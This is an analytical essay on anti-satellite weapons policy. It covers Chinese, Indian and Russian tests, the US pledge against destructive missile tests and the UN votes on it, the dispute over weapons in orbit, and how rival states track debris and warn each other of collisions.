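China kept testing anti-satellite missiles after 2007. Secure World Foundation's *Chinese Direct Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024) lists more than a dozen known or suspected tests since 2005, of which only the one in 2007 left long-lived debris. That test used a missile American intelligence calls the SC-19, which had flown in 2005 and 2006 without hitting anything. In January 2010 China fired it at a ballistic missile instead of a satellite and hit the target at an altitude of about 250 km. Similar tests followed in 2013 and 2014, and at least six more between 2015 and 2023 may belong to the same programme. By 2021 American intelligence judged that China had such weapons in service.

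Testing against a ballistic missile instead of a satellite leaves almost no debris in orbit. Neither the missile nor the interceptor moves fast enough sideways to stay in orbit, so their fragments fall within minutes. The interceptor must still find and strike a small object above the atmosphere, as an anti-satellite weapon must. The Federation of American Scientists notes that a satellite is the easier target because it follows a predictable path and carries no decoys. A state that can hit a missile can therefore be fairly sure of hitting a satellite. According to The Straits Times' *China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources say* (2026), the reported Chinese test of October 2026 also targeted a missile, although the weapon itself was in orbit.

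China has gone 19 years without another known debris-producing test, but it has given up very little to do so, and it is unclear how much it would have gained from a second one. No state has destroyed an orbiting satellite twice with the same type of missile fired from the ground, the sea or the air. One hit may be enough to prove the weapon, which would account for the lack of repeats. That would still leave unexplained why China switched to using missiles as targets, and why the tests of 2008, 2019 and 2021 took place at much lower altitudes than the 2007 test.

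### Reputation and the stake in clean orbits

One explanation is that the reaction to the 2007 test established a norm against creating long-lived debris, and breaking it now damages a state's reputation. The other is that states have put more satellites into orbit and no longer want to endanger them. Under the payoff rule, either change makes a test less attractive, the first by increasing the loss of reputation and the second by increasing the tester's own share of the harm.

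The main evidence that concern for reputation changed China's behaviour comes from *Through a glass, darkly*, an article in The Space Review by Brian Weeden, then a specialist at the Secure World Foundation. The United States had kept quiet about China's tests of 2005 and 2006, which left no debris. After the 2007 test it released a good deal of information, which helped to rouse international anger. Weeden thinks that this criticism, together with the American shot of 2008, "arguably" changed China's behaviour. The timing is consistent with this, because China had already changed targets by its next known test, in 2010, when its fleet was still small compared with the 382 working satellites it had by mid-2020. If China had been responding to the growing number of its own satellites at risk, the change would more likely have been gradual. However, Weeden's argument includes retaliation as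 well as blame, and their effects cannot be separated using the available record.

India's choice of altitude also fits a concern for reputation better than a concern for its own satellites. India had far fewer satellites than the United States or China, so it would have borne only a small part of the harm from a high-altitude test. The head of its defence research agency said the missile could reach 1,000 km and that India had chosen a low orbit to limit debris. A government that cared only about its own satellites would have had little reason to choose a low orbit for that purpose, and even less to call the test "responsible" in public.

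Governments' descriptions of their tests are further evidence of the norm. China now announces its tests as missile-defence trials. In July 2014 the US State Department accused it of testing an anti-satellite weapon, and China replied that it had intercepted a missile. Such denials suggest that governments expect criticism for anti-satellite tests. But they also show how narrow the norm is, since it condemns long-lived debris but not the weapon itself. Weeden suspected that the United States preferred a narrow norm because its own missile defences rely on the same technology and a broader norm would have discredited them too.

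Other facts suggest that a state's own stake in orbit encourages restraint. The United States chose the lowest target and had the most satellites. In June 2020 it owned 1,425 of the world's 2,787 working satellites, or 51 per cent, against 14 per cent for China and 6 per cent for Russia. American officers, including the general in charge of the 1986 experiment, also took care over debris before any international guidelines existed. General John Hyten, who led the Air Force's space command, said in 2015, "Whatever you do, don't create debris." That looks like the rule of a commander with satellites to protect, and it does not depend on what foreign governments think.

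The penalties were also mild. No government is known to have imposed serious sanctions on China over the 2007 test, and the UN subcommittee accepted China's support for the debris guidelines a month later. After India's test, the US State Department only took note of the effort to limit debris. Blame with such mild consequences should not deter a state with much to gain. China has kept testing against missiles rather than satellites long after most people stopped talking about 2007, and its growing number of satellites explains this at least as well as fear of criticism does.

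Concern for reputation therefore seems to better explain China's change of course after 2007 and India's choice of a low target, while the stake in clean orbits seems to better explain American caution and perhaps the length of China's restraint. This is only a judgement, since it rests on four tests in 14 years. Restraint was also easy, whichever the motive, because a state can learn almost everything it wants to know about its weapon by testing it on missile targets and low satellites.

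### Russia's test of 2021

On 15 November 2021, a missile launched from northern Russia hit Cosmos 1408, a dead satellite of about 1,750 kg, at an altitude of 480 km. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2021) identified the missile as the Nudol, which Russia had already flown at least ten times without striking anything. U.S. Space Command could already track 1,500 fragments and expected hundreds of thousands of smaller ones (*Russian Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Test Creates Significant, Long-Lasting Space Debris*, 2021). Seven people aboard the International Space Station, two of them Russian, took shelter in their capsules as the station passed through the debris cloud.

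Russia put at least 50 of its own working satellites at risk, including 25 run by the Defence Ministry, because they flew at heights that the fragments crossed. If a stake in clean orbits were enough to restrain a state, we would expect Russia to have chosen a satellite in a lower orbit as its target, or a missile, as China had done for a decade.

The payoff rule partly explains Russia's test, because it compares a state's stake with its gain. Russia had only about 6 per cent of the world's satellites in 2020, and its share was shrinking as Starlink grew, so other countries bore nearly all the harm. The military gain is harder to see, given the ten earlier flights, though Russia may have wanted to show the weapon to the West three months before it invaded Ukraine. The test therefore fits a version of the stake explanation in which only states with a large share are careful. That version predicts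 American and Chinese caution and Russian carelessness, but not India's caution.

The norm failed too, since Russia knew how governments had reacted to China's test in 2007 and tested anyway. The weak response to India's test in 2019 may have encouraged it. Project Ploughshares reports that some experts think this response helped make such tests seem normal as long as the tester claimed to have limited the debris. Russia made the same claim. It called its critics hypocrites and its fragments harmless, though the astronauts had just taken shelter from them. Testers can dispute whether they have broken a norm against "long-lived" debris, because nobody has agreed how many years that means.

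Even so, Russian officials denied endangering other satellites rather than claiming a right to do so. International lawyers treat such denials as some support for a rule against the act, since a state that hides or plays it down implies that others would be entitled to object. The denial is weak evidence, though, because Russia gave up nothing by making it.

The reaction to Russia's 2021 test was much stronger than the reaction to India's in 2019. The United States, Britain, Germany, France, Canada, Japan and Australia all criticised it, and American anger led directly to the test pledge of April 2022. But much of the difference came from who had tested. Russia's critics were already its opponents. China, whose space station the debris would also pass, said that it was too early to comment. The United States had not officially condemned the test by India, its partner. According to the Federation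 of American Scientists, the American pledge cited the Chinese and Russian tests but left out India's and those of the United States. A state has little reputation to lose by testing if it expects criticism only from opponents who already criticise it for much else.

It is also not certain who in Moscow made the decision. The armed forces may have acted without consulting the Russian space agency, which had cosmonauts on the station, or the foreign ministry, which had to defend the test abroad. China's foreign ministry may have been equally unprepared in 2007, which would explain the 12 days of silence. Both earlier explanations assume that a government weighs the damage to its satellites and its standing before it fires, but the officers who ordered these tests may not have been responsible for either.

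## The pledge against destructive tests and the states that refuse it

On 18 April 2022, five months after Russia's test, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States "commits not to conduct destructive ..." and asked other states to promise the same. According to the White House's *Vice President Harris Advances National Security Norms in Space* (2022), the commitment was the first result of work on norms for military activity in space that Harris had ordered the previous December. One of the government's stated reasons was self-interest, since less debris would also protect American satellites.

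### What the wording leaves free

The pledge covers only destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles. The United States may still fire such a missile at a ballistic missile or at an empty point in space, as Russia did for years before 2021 (Panda and Silverstein, 2022, *The U.S. Moratorium on Anti-Satellite Missile Tests Is a Welcome Shift*). The pledge does not apply to weapons that are already in orbit. It also does not stop the United States from building direct-ascent missiles, deploying them and using them in a war, a point the Secure World Foundation made to American officials in 2025 as a reason to keep the pledge.

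The pledge's narrow wording makes it a weak limit on weapons but a fairly strong one on debris, because it covers the kind of test that has made most of the debris from past tests. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (2022), 16 destructive tests since 1968 had left more than 6,300 pieces. Only five of them used a missile fired from the ground, the sea or the air: the American tests of 1985 and 2008 and those of China, India and Russia. Most of the others were Soviet trials of interceptors that first went into orbit, which the pledge would have allowed. The fragment counts for the five missile tests add up to about 5,900 pieces, or roughly nine-tenths of the total.

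Any administration can also abandon the U.S. pledge, because Congress has never made it law, as a Lowy Institute article pointed out in October 2026. In December 2022 Senator Dianne Feinstein and Representative Ted Lieu introduced resolutions on the subject, but the Senate text only expressed support, and both lapsed with that Congress. Nobody has introduced a binding bill since. The article considers three explanations: the Pentagon wants freedom of action, Congress forgot, or the White House likes having a promise it can drop. It finds the record equally consistent with the last two. In May 2025 a Pentagon official did warn Congress against "unworkable and disingenuous treaties or standards that constrain our freedom of action", but the article found no Pentagon view on writing the pledge into law. The Secure World Foundation reports that the Defense Department strongly supported the pledge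 when the government made it.

### Who has joined

Canada, New Zealand, Germany, Japan, Britain, South Korea, Switzerland, Australia and France had made the same pledge by the end of 2022. By January 2025, 37 states had followed the United States, for a total of 38. The other three states that have destroyed satellites with missiles are not among them.

Most of the 38 give up nothing by making the pledge, because they have no missile that can reach a satellite. Their benefit B in the payoff rule is therefore zero. For this reason, Panda and Silverstein advised Washington to concentrate on states that could quickly build such a weapon from their missile or missile-defence programmes. They named France, Israel and Japan, along with India, which already has one. France and Japan joined within the year, and their pledges mean more than most because both countries gave up an option they had.

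Pledges from states that give up nothing by making them may still help. When more governments have condemned a kind of test, a state that carries one out can expect to offend more of them, which raises R, the loss of reputation in the payoff rule. By January 2025, 54 companies from 17 countries had also signed a statement of support that the Secure World Foundation organised.

### The vote of December 2022

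The United States then took the idea to the United Nations. On 7 December 2022 the General Assembly voted 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions, to call on all states to make the commitment. SpacePolicyOnline's *U.N. Approves Resolution Not to Conduct Destructive ASAT Tests* lists the opponents as Belarus, Bolivia, the Central African Republic, China, Cuba, Iran, Nicaragua, Russia and Syria. India and Pakistan abstained. Twenty members did not vote.

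General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding. The UN General Assembly's *Destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile testing* (2022) calls the pledge an "urgent, initial measure" and recognises that other anti-satellite weapons might do similar harm. Of the 155 states that voted to urge everyone to make the pledge, at least 117 had not made it themselves two years later. Many of them probably saw no reason to renounce a weapon they could never build, but the vote is still a poor measure of how many governments have committed themselves.

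The committee votes five weeks earlier are more informative because the same delegates voted on rival proposals in one afternoon. The UN General Assembly First Committee (2022) recorded these results.

| Proposal, 1 November 2022 | For | Against | Abstaining | United States | Russia and China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British text on responsible behaviour in space | 165 | 7 | 5 | For | Against | Abstained |
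| American text against destructive missile tests | 154 | 8 | 10 | For | Against | Abstained |
| Russian text on not being first to place weapons in space | 123 | 50 | 4 | Against | For | For |

About 95 states, roughly half the members of the UN, voted for both the American and the Russian texts, treating a rule against debris as compatible with a rule against weapons in orbit. The states that would not accept both were mainly the United States and its allies on one side and Russia, China and a few of their partners on the other. A State Department official told Breaking Defense that the American text had strong support from developing countries that are often sceptical of American proposals. Most of those countries also backed the Russian text.

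### The case for a treaty against weapons in orbit

Russia and China have long proposed a treaty, last revised in 2014, under which states would not put weapons in orbit or use force against each other's satellites. They object that the American pledge deals with debris, which is a side effect of the weapons. A state that keeps the pledge can still deploy hundreds of missiles able to destroy satellites, station more weapons in orbit and fire all of them on the first day of a war, creating far worse debris than any test. The pledge also came from a state that had already destroyed two satellites with missiles and had little left to learn from a third.

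This comes from a fear about nuclear weapons. Russia and China deter an attack by being able to strike back with whatever missiles survive it. If the United States could shoot down those few survivors, it might be less afraid to strike first. Interceptors in orbit would be especially worrying because they could attack missiles soon after launch, before the missiles release warheads and decoys. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited the United States and the Soviet Union to a single defended site with 100 interceptors and banned interceptors based in space. The United States left the treaty in 2002, and no agreement has limited missile defences since.

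Iran, which voted against the American text, made the general argument for law over norms at the UN in July 2026. Its ambassador, Sayyadnejad (2026), said that "responsible behaviour" is a vague standard that each government interprets to suit itself, and that technologically advanced countries should not be the only ones to define what makes space safe. He cited recent Israeli and American attacks on Iranian space facilities on the ground as proof that such norms prevent nothing. The attacks do show how narrow the norms are, but the UN Charter, which is binding, already forbids most attacks of this kind and did not prevent them either.

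### The case for rules of behaviour

American governments of both parties have rejected the Russian–Chinese draft as "fundamentally flawed". According to Raju's chapter *Space security governance* (2026) in the yearbook of SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, they object that the draft does not properly define a weapon in space, does not cover all the threats to satellites and has no robust way to check compliance.

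Space weapons are hard to define. A satellite with a robotic arm can refuel another satellite, drag away debris or tear off a rival's antenna, and nobody can tell from its design which of these its owner intends. A ban on space weapons would either forbid useful machines or allow weapons that their owners describe as something else. Actions are easier to observe, since everyone can see when a missile has broken up a satellite. The State Department stressed in April 2022 that many parties could verify the pledge and identify anyone who broke it.

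Rules of behaviour lose this advantage once they go beyond explosions. Raju notes that there is no agreed definition of a "proximity operation", in which one satellite manoeuvres near another, and no explicit duty to give notice of one. In March 2025 American officials accused China of practising "dogfighting" in space by flying five of its own spacecraft close to one another. That September an American satellite approached a British military one, by agreement, and both governments called the operation a success. These manoeuvres may have had different purposes, and a rule against threatening approaches would need a way to tell them apart. The pledge avoids this difficulty only because destructive tests leave wreckage.

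The American position has also hardened. The annual UN resolution on preventing an arms race in space passed without a vote in committee in 2022. In 2025 only the United States and Israel voted against it, and the United States said it did so because the resolution mentioned the Russian–Chinese draft. In October 2025 the United States' *Thematic Discussion on Outer Space* (2025) called for moving beyond the UN's "narrow focus" on binding measures against placing weapons in space.

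### Whether either side gives up anything

The Lowy Institute article argues that each side offers a binding rule only where it gives up little that it values. The United States has not offered a binding rule, but comparing the two proposals makes the pattern clear.

| Action | American pledge | Russian–Chinese draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying one's own satellite in a test with a missile from the ground | Forbidden | Allowed |
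| Building such missiles and testing them on other targets | Allowed | Allowed |
| Placing a weapon in orbit | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Destroying one's own satellite in a test with a weapon in orbit | Allowed | Ruled out, since the weapon could not be there |
| Using force against another member's satellite | Allowed | Forbidden |

"Allowed" here means only that the text in question does not forbid the action, though other law may. Neither proposal would stop a state from building ground-launched missiles and testing them harmlessly, as the United States, Russia and China all do or can do.

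When the United States made the pledge, it had not destroyed a satellite since 2008. Panda and Silverstein say the pledge largely put existing policy into words, and note that Washington had not stated any intention since the Cold War to field a missile built specifically to destroy satellites. The treaty would have forbidden the orbital interceptors that Washington later decided to build. Russia and China would give up more under the pledge than under the treaty. Both already have ground-launched missiles, and Panda and Silverstein observe that neither acknowledges these as space weapons, even while promoting a treaty against the use of force in space.

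This explains each side's offers better than its refusals. China has not made lasting debris with a missile test for 19 years and has a growing fleet to protect, so it would give up almost nothing by joining the pledge, yet it will not join. Russia's case is similar, because it had already shown that its missile worked when the United States announced the pledge. Their refusal must have another reason. The American announcement named only China and Russia as offenders, so joining would have looked like an admission of guilt. Refusing may also be a way to bargain, since a state that accepts the rule its rival wants has less to offer in exchange for the rule it wants itself. It is unclear from the available statements which reason matters more, but both are political and have little to do with the value of the tests.

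India's votes are harder to interpret. It abstained on the American text and supported the Russian one. It may prefer limits on weapons to a rule that singles out the kind of test it conducted in 2019, and it may also want to keep the option of testing again.

A state can also propose limits it won't have to follow, when the other side is certain to reject them. China could keep recommending a ban on weapons in orbit while building such weapons itself, as long as Washington refused the ban. This has been more than a theoretical possibility since the autumn of 2026.

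### The UN talks of July 2026

A single UN working group, open to all member states, now discusses both norms and a treaty. It replaced two groups that would have dealt with them separately. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists two five-day sessions a year until 2028. Delegates spent the first session, in April 2025, on procedure. Raju reports that Russia was said to have kept raising objections while many other delegations wanted to begin on the substance.

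The third session met in Geneva from 6 to 10 July 2026. Its agenda included the deliberate destruction of satellites, self-restraint, close approaches and the protection of civilian services. Canada and Pakistan presented working papers at a side event, according to the organisers' account, VCDNP's *Concrete Measures and Language on Addressing Space Threats* (2026). The papers at least moved the talks toward possible results. Some delegations asked for a ban on missile tests that create debris, and a few wanted it to be legally binding. Others replied that such a ban would not cover developing, deploying or using the weapons, or any weapons based in space. Delegates also disagreed about how to check compliance and where to begin.

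The American delegate called the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 "essential and sufficient", dismissed bans on technologies as unworkable and listed seven proposals for responsible behaviour. The pledge against destructive tests was not among them, according to the Lowy Institute article. Washington has not necessarily withdrawn the pledge, but a government that wanted it to become a norm would normally repeat it, especially at a meeting with destructive tests on the agenda.

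Some of the ideas put forward in Geneva would have closed gaps in the pledge. The Secure World Foundation suggested in its *Statement to the Open-ended Working Group* (2026) that states promise not to create large amounts of debris on purpose. That promise would cover a satellite that rams another as well as a missile launched from the ground. But states would again have difficulty agreeing on what counts as a large amount, since India and Russia both described the debris from their tests as harmless. The title of the agenda item on destruction included the words "determined to be necessary", much like the exception in the UN debris guidelines of 2007.

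In August the European Union took a middle position, telling the UN's disarmament conference that it wanted norms of behaviour, with binding agreements later, as The Brussels Times' *EU warns of rising threats in space* (2026) reports. About half of the UN's members had voted for much the same combination in 2022, but it has not persuaded the states that have the weapons.

### How much a destructive test is worth

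In an August 2026 essay for the Federation of American Scientists, Matt Korda and Nivedita Raju sought a way around the deadlock. Diplomats had talked mostly about the harm debris does. The essay argues that they should also talk about how little a state gains from making it, since a government may accept a ban more readily if it believes it gives up nothing useful.

They give four reasons. A destructive test harms whoever is nearby, including the tester's own forces and friends, so it cannot put pressure on one opponent alone. Everyone knows at once who did it, which isolates the tester politically. It reveals nothing new, because rivals already follow each other's missile programmes closely. And it is not needed to prove the weapon, which can be tested against ballistic missiles instead. They also argue that the United States would probably not have made its pledge if it had doubted that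 its missiles would work.

Another reason, according to the Secure World Foundation, is that armed forces increasingly rely on networks of hundreds or thousands of small satellites, so a missile that destroys one achieves very little. General Chance Saltzman, who led the American Space Force, warned in a 2024 paper that a destructive war in space would endanger the satellites his own side needs.

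Each part of this argument is open to objection. Four governments did carry out such tests, and it is unlikely that all of them misjudged their own interests. Some of what they gained may have been domestic prestige or the confidence of the officers who would have to fire the weapon, and an analysis of military signalling would leave out both. The Lowy Institute article includes an imagined reply from a Pentagon planner, that it is hard to trust a weapon nobody may test destructively. The American example is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the United States had already hit two satellites and could base its confidence on that. Korda and Raju's reasoning applies best to states with advanced missile defences. A country without them might find a satellite the simplest target to practise on, as India perhaps did.

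If the argument is right, the pledge is also a weaker example of restraint, because giving up a useless test is no sacrifice. But the benefit to everyone else does not depend on the size of the sacrifice. In terms of the payoff rule, a high-altitude test with a small B and a very large D is the kind of act that a rule should stop first, and a rule that requires states to give up little is more likely to last.

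### Why missile defence gets in the way

A ban on the missiles themselves would meet a much greater obstacle, because an interceptor built to stop ballistic missiles is also an anti-satellite weapon. Both need a rocket, a guidance system and a vehicle that steers into its target. Korda and Raju give a rule of thumb for how high such a weapon can reach. If a missile leaves the ground at speed v, and g is the strength of gravity, its greatest range on a flat Earth is

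R = v²/g

when the crew fires it at 45 degrees, and its greatest height is

H = v²/(2g)

when the crew fires it straight up. So H is half of R. An interceptor with a range of 2,000 km could reach about 1,000 km, which is above most satellites in low Earth orbit. The curve of the Earth, the weakening of gravity with height and the drag of the air all change the result somewhat, but the estimate is good enough to show that every country with long-range missile defences could attack satellites.

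Governments that rely on missile defence will therefore not accept limits on anti-satellite missiles themselves, and they may suspect that any rule about testing is a first step toward such limits. Korda and Raju propose banning only tests that make debris, without restricting the missiles. Missile-defence tests, which leave almost no debris in orbit, could continue. Korda and Raju would also extend the ban to weapons already in orbit and have the text acknowledge every state that has made debris in tests, including the United States and India, so that it no longer reads as an accusation against Russia and China.

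That would probably remove one reason for refusing, but it would not address the dispute over weapons in orbit, which has become the main reason since 2025.

### Weapons in orbit

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a missile defence, now called Golden Dome, to protect the whole United States from any adversary. It would include hundreds or perhaps thousands of interceptors in orbit. The Pentagon expects to spend about $185 billion over the first ten years, while the Congressional Budget Office estimates $1.2 trillion over twenty. The Space Force has committed $3.2 billion to 12 companies for parts of the system and hopes for a first test in 2028, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne.

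The numbers are so large because an interceptor in low orbit is close enough to any given launch site for only a few minutes on each circuit. To keep one in range at all times, a country needs many spread around the globe. In May 2025, China and Russia jointly condemned the plan as turning space into "an arena for armed confrontation". A Russian official had already said that the plan ended the prospects for reducing nuclear arsenals.

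In September 2026 the US Air Force Secretary, Troy Meink, disclosed that the United States already had weapons in orbit, which he called "on-orbit space control weapons". He did not explain what they do or when they were launched. China responded by warning of an arms race.

In late October 2026, according to people who spoke to Reuters anonymously, a Chinese satellite called Shiyan-33 fired a projectile at a missile that China had launched from the ground. The satellite is about the size of a large car and went up in March. Chinese state media had described its mission as experiments on the space environment. Radar data from LeoLabs show that it changed altitude slightly several times around the time of the test. Nobody outside China is known to have established whether the projectile hit the missile. Two of the sources said that the test left no debris field dangerous to other spacecraft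 (The Straits Times, *China tested new space weapon in orbit in October, sources say*, 2026).

The Pentagon confirmed that it knew of a Chinese space weapon test but did not confirm these details. A spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington said that it was not aware of one and repeated that China opposes putting weapons in space. President Trump told reporters, "We test weapons in space." American officials also consider the Chinese weapon a threat to satellites, because a projectile that can chase a missile can do the same to a spacecraft.

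The October test supports both sides of the treaty debate. China described the satellite as scientific and then apparently fired a weapon from it, which illustrates the American objection that a ban on weapons in orbit is impossible to verify. But the Americans had also secretly put weapons in orbit. No rule forbade this, and Russia and China say it will happen without a treaty.

None of this breaks the American pledge. A state that had signed it could use an orbital weapon to destroy one of its own satellites at 850 km without violating it.

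### Restraining the debris and not the weapon

No state is known to have destroyed a satellite in a test since November 2021, although three have been developing weapons that could. In this period the United States has admitted to weapons in orbit, China has fired one, and Russia's military satellites have kept making close approaches, most recently to a commercial ICEYE satellite in October 2026. Governments seem to have tacitly agreed to compete over the weapons but avoid creating debris.

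The five years without a destructive missile test are weak evidence that the pledge works. Before the pledge existed, eleven years passed between the American shootdown of a satellite in 2008 and the Indian test in 2019, so the present gap would be unremarkable even if the pledge had no effect.

It is also possible that no state is showing restraint. The October test may have left no debris only because the Chinese projectile missed. Trevithick and Altman (2026), in *Pentagon “Aware” Of Chinese Space-Based Weapon Test*, note that a state can fire a projectile in orbit without aiming it at anything, as the United States accused Russia of doing in 2020. A weapon meant for missiles is naturally tested on missiles, which fall back to Earth by themselves. Such tests would be clean without any deliberate restraint, much as some light satellites meet the 25-year limit only because they happen to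 fly low.

Orbital interceptors may leave somewhat more debris in orbit than ground-launched ones, even when the target is a missile. A projectile fired from a satellite starts at orbital speed, so if it shatters against a missile, some of its pieces could stay in orbit. At an altitude of a few hundred kilometres, most of them would come down within days or months. But the United States and China may one day test such weapons as often as they now test missile defences, and no existing pledge sets a maximum altitude for those tests.

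The more serious weakness is that the pledge covers tests but not attacks in wartime. No state has ever used a missile against another's satellite, more from fear of escalation than from concern about debris. If that fear stopped restraining states, a few days of fighting could leave more fragments than all the tests since 1968, even if every state had kept the pledge until then.

A binding treaty would not necessarily do better either. The Outer Space Treaty already forbids nuclear weapons in orbit, and Russia is a party to it. In 2024 American officials accused Russia of developing a nuclear-armed satellite that could disable many other satellites, much as Starfish Prime did by accident, and indicated that an unarmed trial version might already be in orbit. In November 2026 German media, citing unnamed military and intelligence sources, reported that Russia might be close to launching the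 nuclear-armed version. The German authorities said they took the reports seriously but did not confirm them, and Russia has not commented.

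## How rivals watch and warn each other

A promise not to destroy satellites is worth more if others are sure to notice a breach, and in low Earth orbit they almost certainly would. Rival states watch the same orbits with their own instruments. The US Space Force tracks objects larger than 10 cm with a network of ground sensors, and its Space Fence radar, in service since 2020, can track some smaller ones. The company Vimpel and a research institute in Moscow maintain a separate Russian catalogue. ESA merges the US and Russian data. The European Union pools its members' sensors, and companies such as LeoLabs run their own radars.

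D'Amico and colleagues describe how radars and telescopes measure an object as it passes, and how analysts fit an orbit to the measurements to predict where the object will be or calculate where it was earlier. Apart from slow changes due to drag and the Earth's uneven gravity, a fragment keeps returning to the point where it broke off. So if a hundred new objects trace back to one point at one moment, and a known satellite was passing through that point then, they came from that satellite.

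### From break-up to accusation

Some evidence of Russia's anti-satellite test of 15 November 2021 was public before the missile flew. Warnings to shipping dated 9 and 10 November announced rocket launches over parts of the Barents and Laptev seas between 02:00 and 05:00 universal time on the 15th, with the 17th as a backup date. An independent satellite watcher later mapped the two areas in SatTrackCam's *The Russian Federation conducted a destructive ASAT test on Kosmos 1408* (2021). Their positions suggested a missile flying from the Plesetsk launch site towards the pole, and Cosmos 1408 had passed along much the same path at about 02:52.

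EU SST (2021), the European Union's tracking service, put the break-up at about 02:47. That morning the International Space Station, whose crew had taken shelter, crossed the plane of the old satellite's orbit twice on every circuit. The American company Slingshot Aerospace reports that its telescopes in Morocco detected the debris cloud within a few hours of the impact, with pieces moving away from a single point. According to The War Zone's *Russian Anti-Satellite Test Produces Dangerous Debris Cloud In Orbit*, the British satellite-database firm Seradata reported 14 tracked pieces of debris and then a suspected missile strike. U.S. Space Command named Russia as responsible the same day, followed by the State Department.

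Other trackers took longer to confirm the scale. By 16 November a LeoLabs radar in Costa Rica had picked up well over 100 new objects, according to SpaceDaily's *LeoLabs Australia's Space Tracking Centre releases first images of Russian space debris* (2021). European sensors were following 114 fragments on 18 November and 608 on the 24th, while European simulations suggested that 1,000 to 2,000 were large enough to detect. For more than a week, the American military was the main source for the figure of 1,500 pieces. Some early details from private sources were also wrong. Seradata told Cranny-Evans (2021) that the missile took off at around 06:30. Even if that was Moscow time, it is about 45 minutes after the European estimate of the break-up.

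The fragments' orbits showed which satellite had broken up, and when and where, but not why, because satellites can also explode on their own. In this case the launch warnings pointed to a missile, and both the launch site and the satellite were Russian. The United States has satellites that detect the heat of missile engines, which may be why it could name Russia so quickly.

Tracing debris is much harder in higher orbits. ESA counts 4,772 objects added in low Earth orbit in 2025, all but one of which could be linked to a launch. Another 3,716 were added elsewhere, and 3,508 of those could not be linked to a launch. Many of these are probably fragments of break-ups that nobody has identified, similar to the 1978 explosion of a Soviet satellite that stayed secret until 1992. A destructive test in geostationary orbit would probably still come to light, since operators there would notice a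 missing satellite, but outsiders would find it harder to work out what had happened.

### What tracking cannot show

Trackers can see where an object goes, but they usually have to guess what its owner is trying to do. A satellite that photographs the ground fires its engine from time to time to stay on the same track over the Earth. ESA notes that avoiding a collision or draining leftover fuel can look the same. Outsiders therefore cannot check how often an operator dodges other satellites, or whether it ignores warnings. They depend on the operator to report this, and few regulators require it to.

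A satellite's sudden failure can be just as ambiguous. D'Amico and colleagues warn that if an untracked fragment disabled a military satellite, a government might mistake the strike for an attack. They suggest that the United States work with Russia and China on ways for every country to tell debris strikes from attacks. This would be a modest form of cooperation, and all of them would lose from a war started by mistake.

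Satellites that approach other satellites are harder still to interpret, since a craft built to repair another satellite can also damage it. In January 2025 China launched a satellite to test refuelling in orbit, and it manoeuvred near another spacecraft that June and again in November. Raju reports that China published little about the mission, which led American specialists to speculate about its purpose. She also criticises the American officials who spoke of "dogfighting", since the satellites were all Chinese and nothing showed that they were preparing for combat. But air forces also practise combat with their own aircraft, so the satellites' movements are consistent with the officials' interpretation too.

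France and the United States carried out a joint close approach in December 2025 and announced it afterwards, as the United States and Britain had done that September. A rule requiring notice of close approaches would require similar openness between rivals. Notice would not prove a satellite's purpose. China, for example, had described the satellite that reportedly fired a projectile in October 2026 as a scientific mission. Even so, a state that had announced an inspection would find it harder to explain a different manoeuvre, and an approach without notice would be a reason for suspicion.

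### The Starlink dispute of 2021

Ordinary traffic can also lead to accusations. In a note to the UN Secretary-General in December 2021, China complained that its space station had twice moved to avoid Starlink satellites. The first, Starlink-1095, had descended from about 555 km to 382 km before it came close on 1 July. The second, Starlink-2305, came close on 21 October while it was manoeuvring continuously. China said it did not know how the satellite would manoeuvre and could not estimate its path well enough to rule out a collision.

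The Space Review's *The Starlink-China Space Station near-collision* (2022) compares the two governments' accounts with calculations by the astronomer Jonathan McDowell, who used public orbital data. McDowell found that both approaches had happened as China described. Without the station's manoeuvre in October, the two craft would have passed within 1 km of each other. In July the Starlink satellite seems to have made a small avoidance burn at about the same time as the station. This is dangerous because two craft can steer back into each other's path if their operators don't coordinate.

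The United States replied in January 2022 that Space Command had not found a significant probability of collision in either case, so no emergency warning was needed (US Mission to the UN in Vienna, *Note verbale datée du 28 janvier 2022*, 2022). It added that it knew of no Chinese attempt to make contact before the complaint. China's foreign ministry said it had sent several emails and received no answer. It also said the United States had no right to set the threshold for an emergency by itself, as Zhao (2022) reported in *China hits back at US after satellite near-misses*.

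Both governments may have been sincere about the danger. NASA looks closely at any object predicted to enter a box around the International Space Station, 4 km deep and 50 km on each side, and a pass at 1 km would be well inside it. The American reply referred instead to a probability, which depends on how well the trackers know both orbits. When a satellite is thrusting continuously and outsiders do not know its plan, its possible positions spread over a large volume, so the calculated chance that it will hit the station can be very low. The uncertainty that alarmed the Chinese controllers may therefore have lowered the American figure. Neither government published its numbers, so this explanation is a guess.

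In February 2022 China began publishing its space station's orbit every day. That made it easier for SpaceX to avoid the station, but did not settle who should warn whom. The United States wanted the two countries to handle such cases directly, while China had gone to the UN.

### Warnings between China and the United States

The American military has sent collision warnings to the Chinese government since November 2014. NASA has less freedom to deal with China because of the Wolf Amendment, a clause Congress has put into its spending laws every year since 2011. The House Science Committee says the clause restricts several bodies, including NASA and the White House's science office. NASA has still sent safety notices. Alvin Drew, its director for space sustainability, said that for years the agency had told the Chinese when two satellites might collide, asked them not to maneuver and offered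 to steer around them.

On 2 October 2025 Drew told the International Astronautical Congress in Sydney that China's space agency had contacted NASA the day before about a possible collision, the first time it had done so. It recommended that NASA's satellite hold still and offered to move its own. *CNSA Initiates First-Ever Collision Avoidance Call with NASA at IAC 2025* (Payne, 2025) and *China and U.S. take initial steps toward space-traffic coordination* (Werner, 2025) both rely on Drew's account. Neither names the satellites or gives the predicted distance between them, so outsiders cannot check how serious the case was. However, Drew had little reason to invent it, and China said in a government paper that November that it sends collision alerts to other states.

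"First" here means the first notice that China's agency initiated with NASA. China may have messaged other American bodies earlier, as it said it did in 2021. The notice was still an improvement on the 2021 dispute, because it settled beforehand which of the two would move. According to Werner, Drew also said that a Chinese constellation had contacted SpaceX, and Drew saw this as part of a coordinated signal from China.

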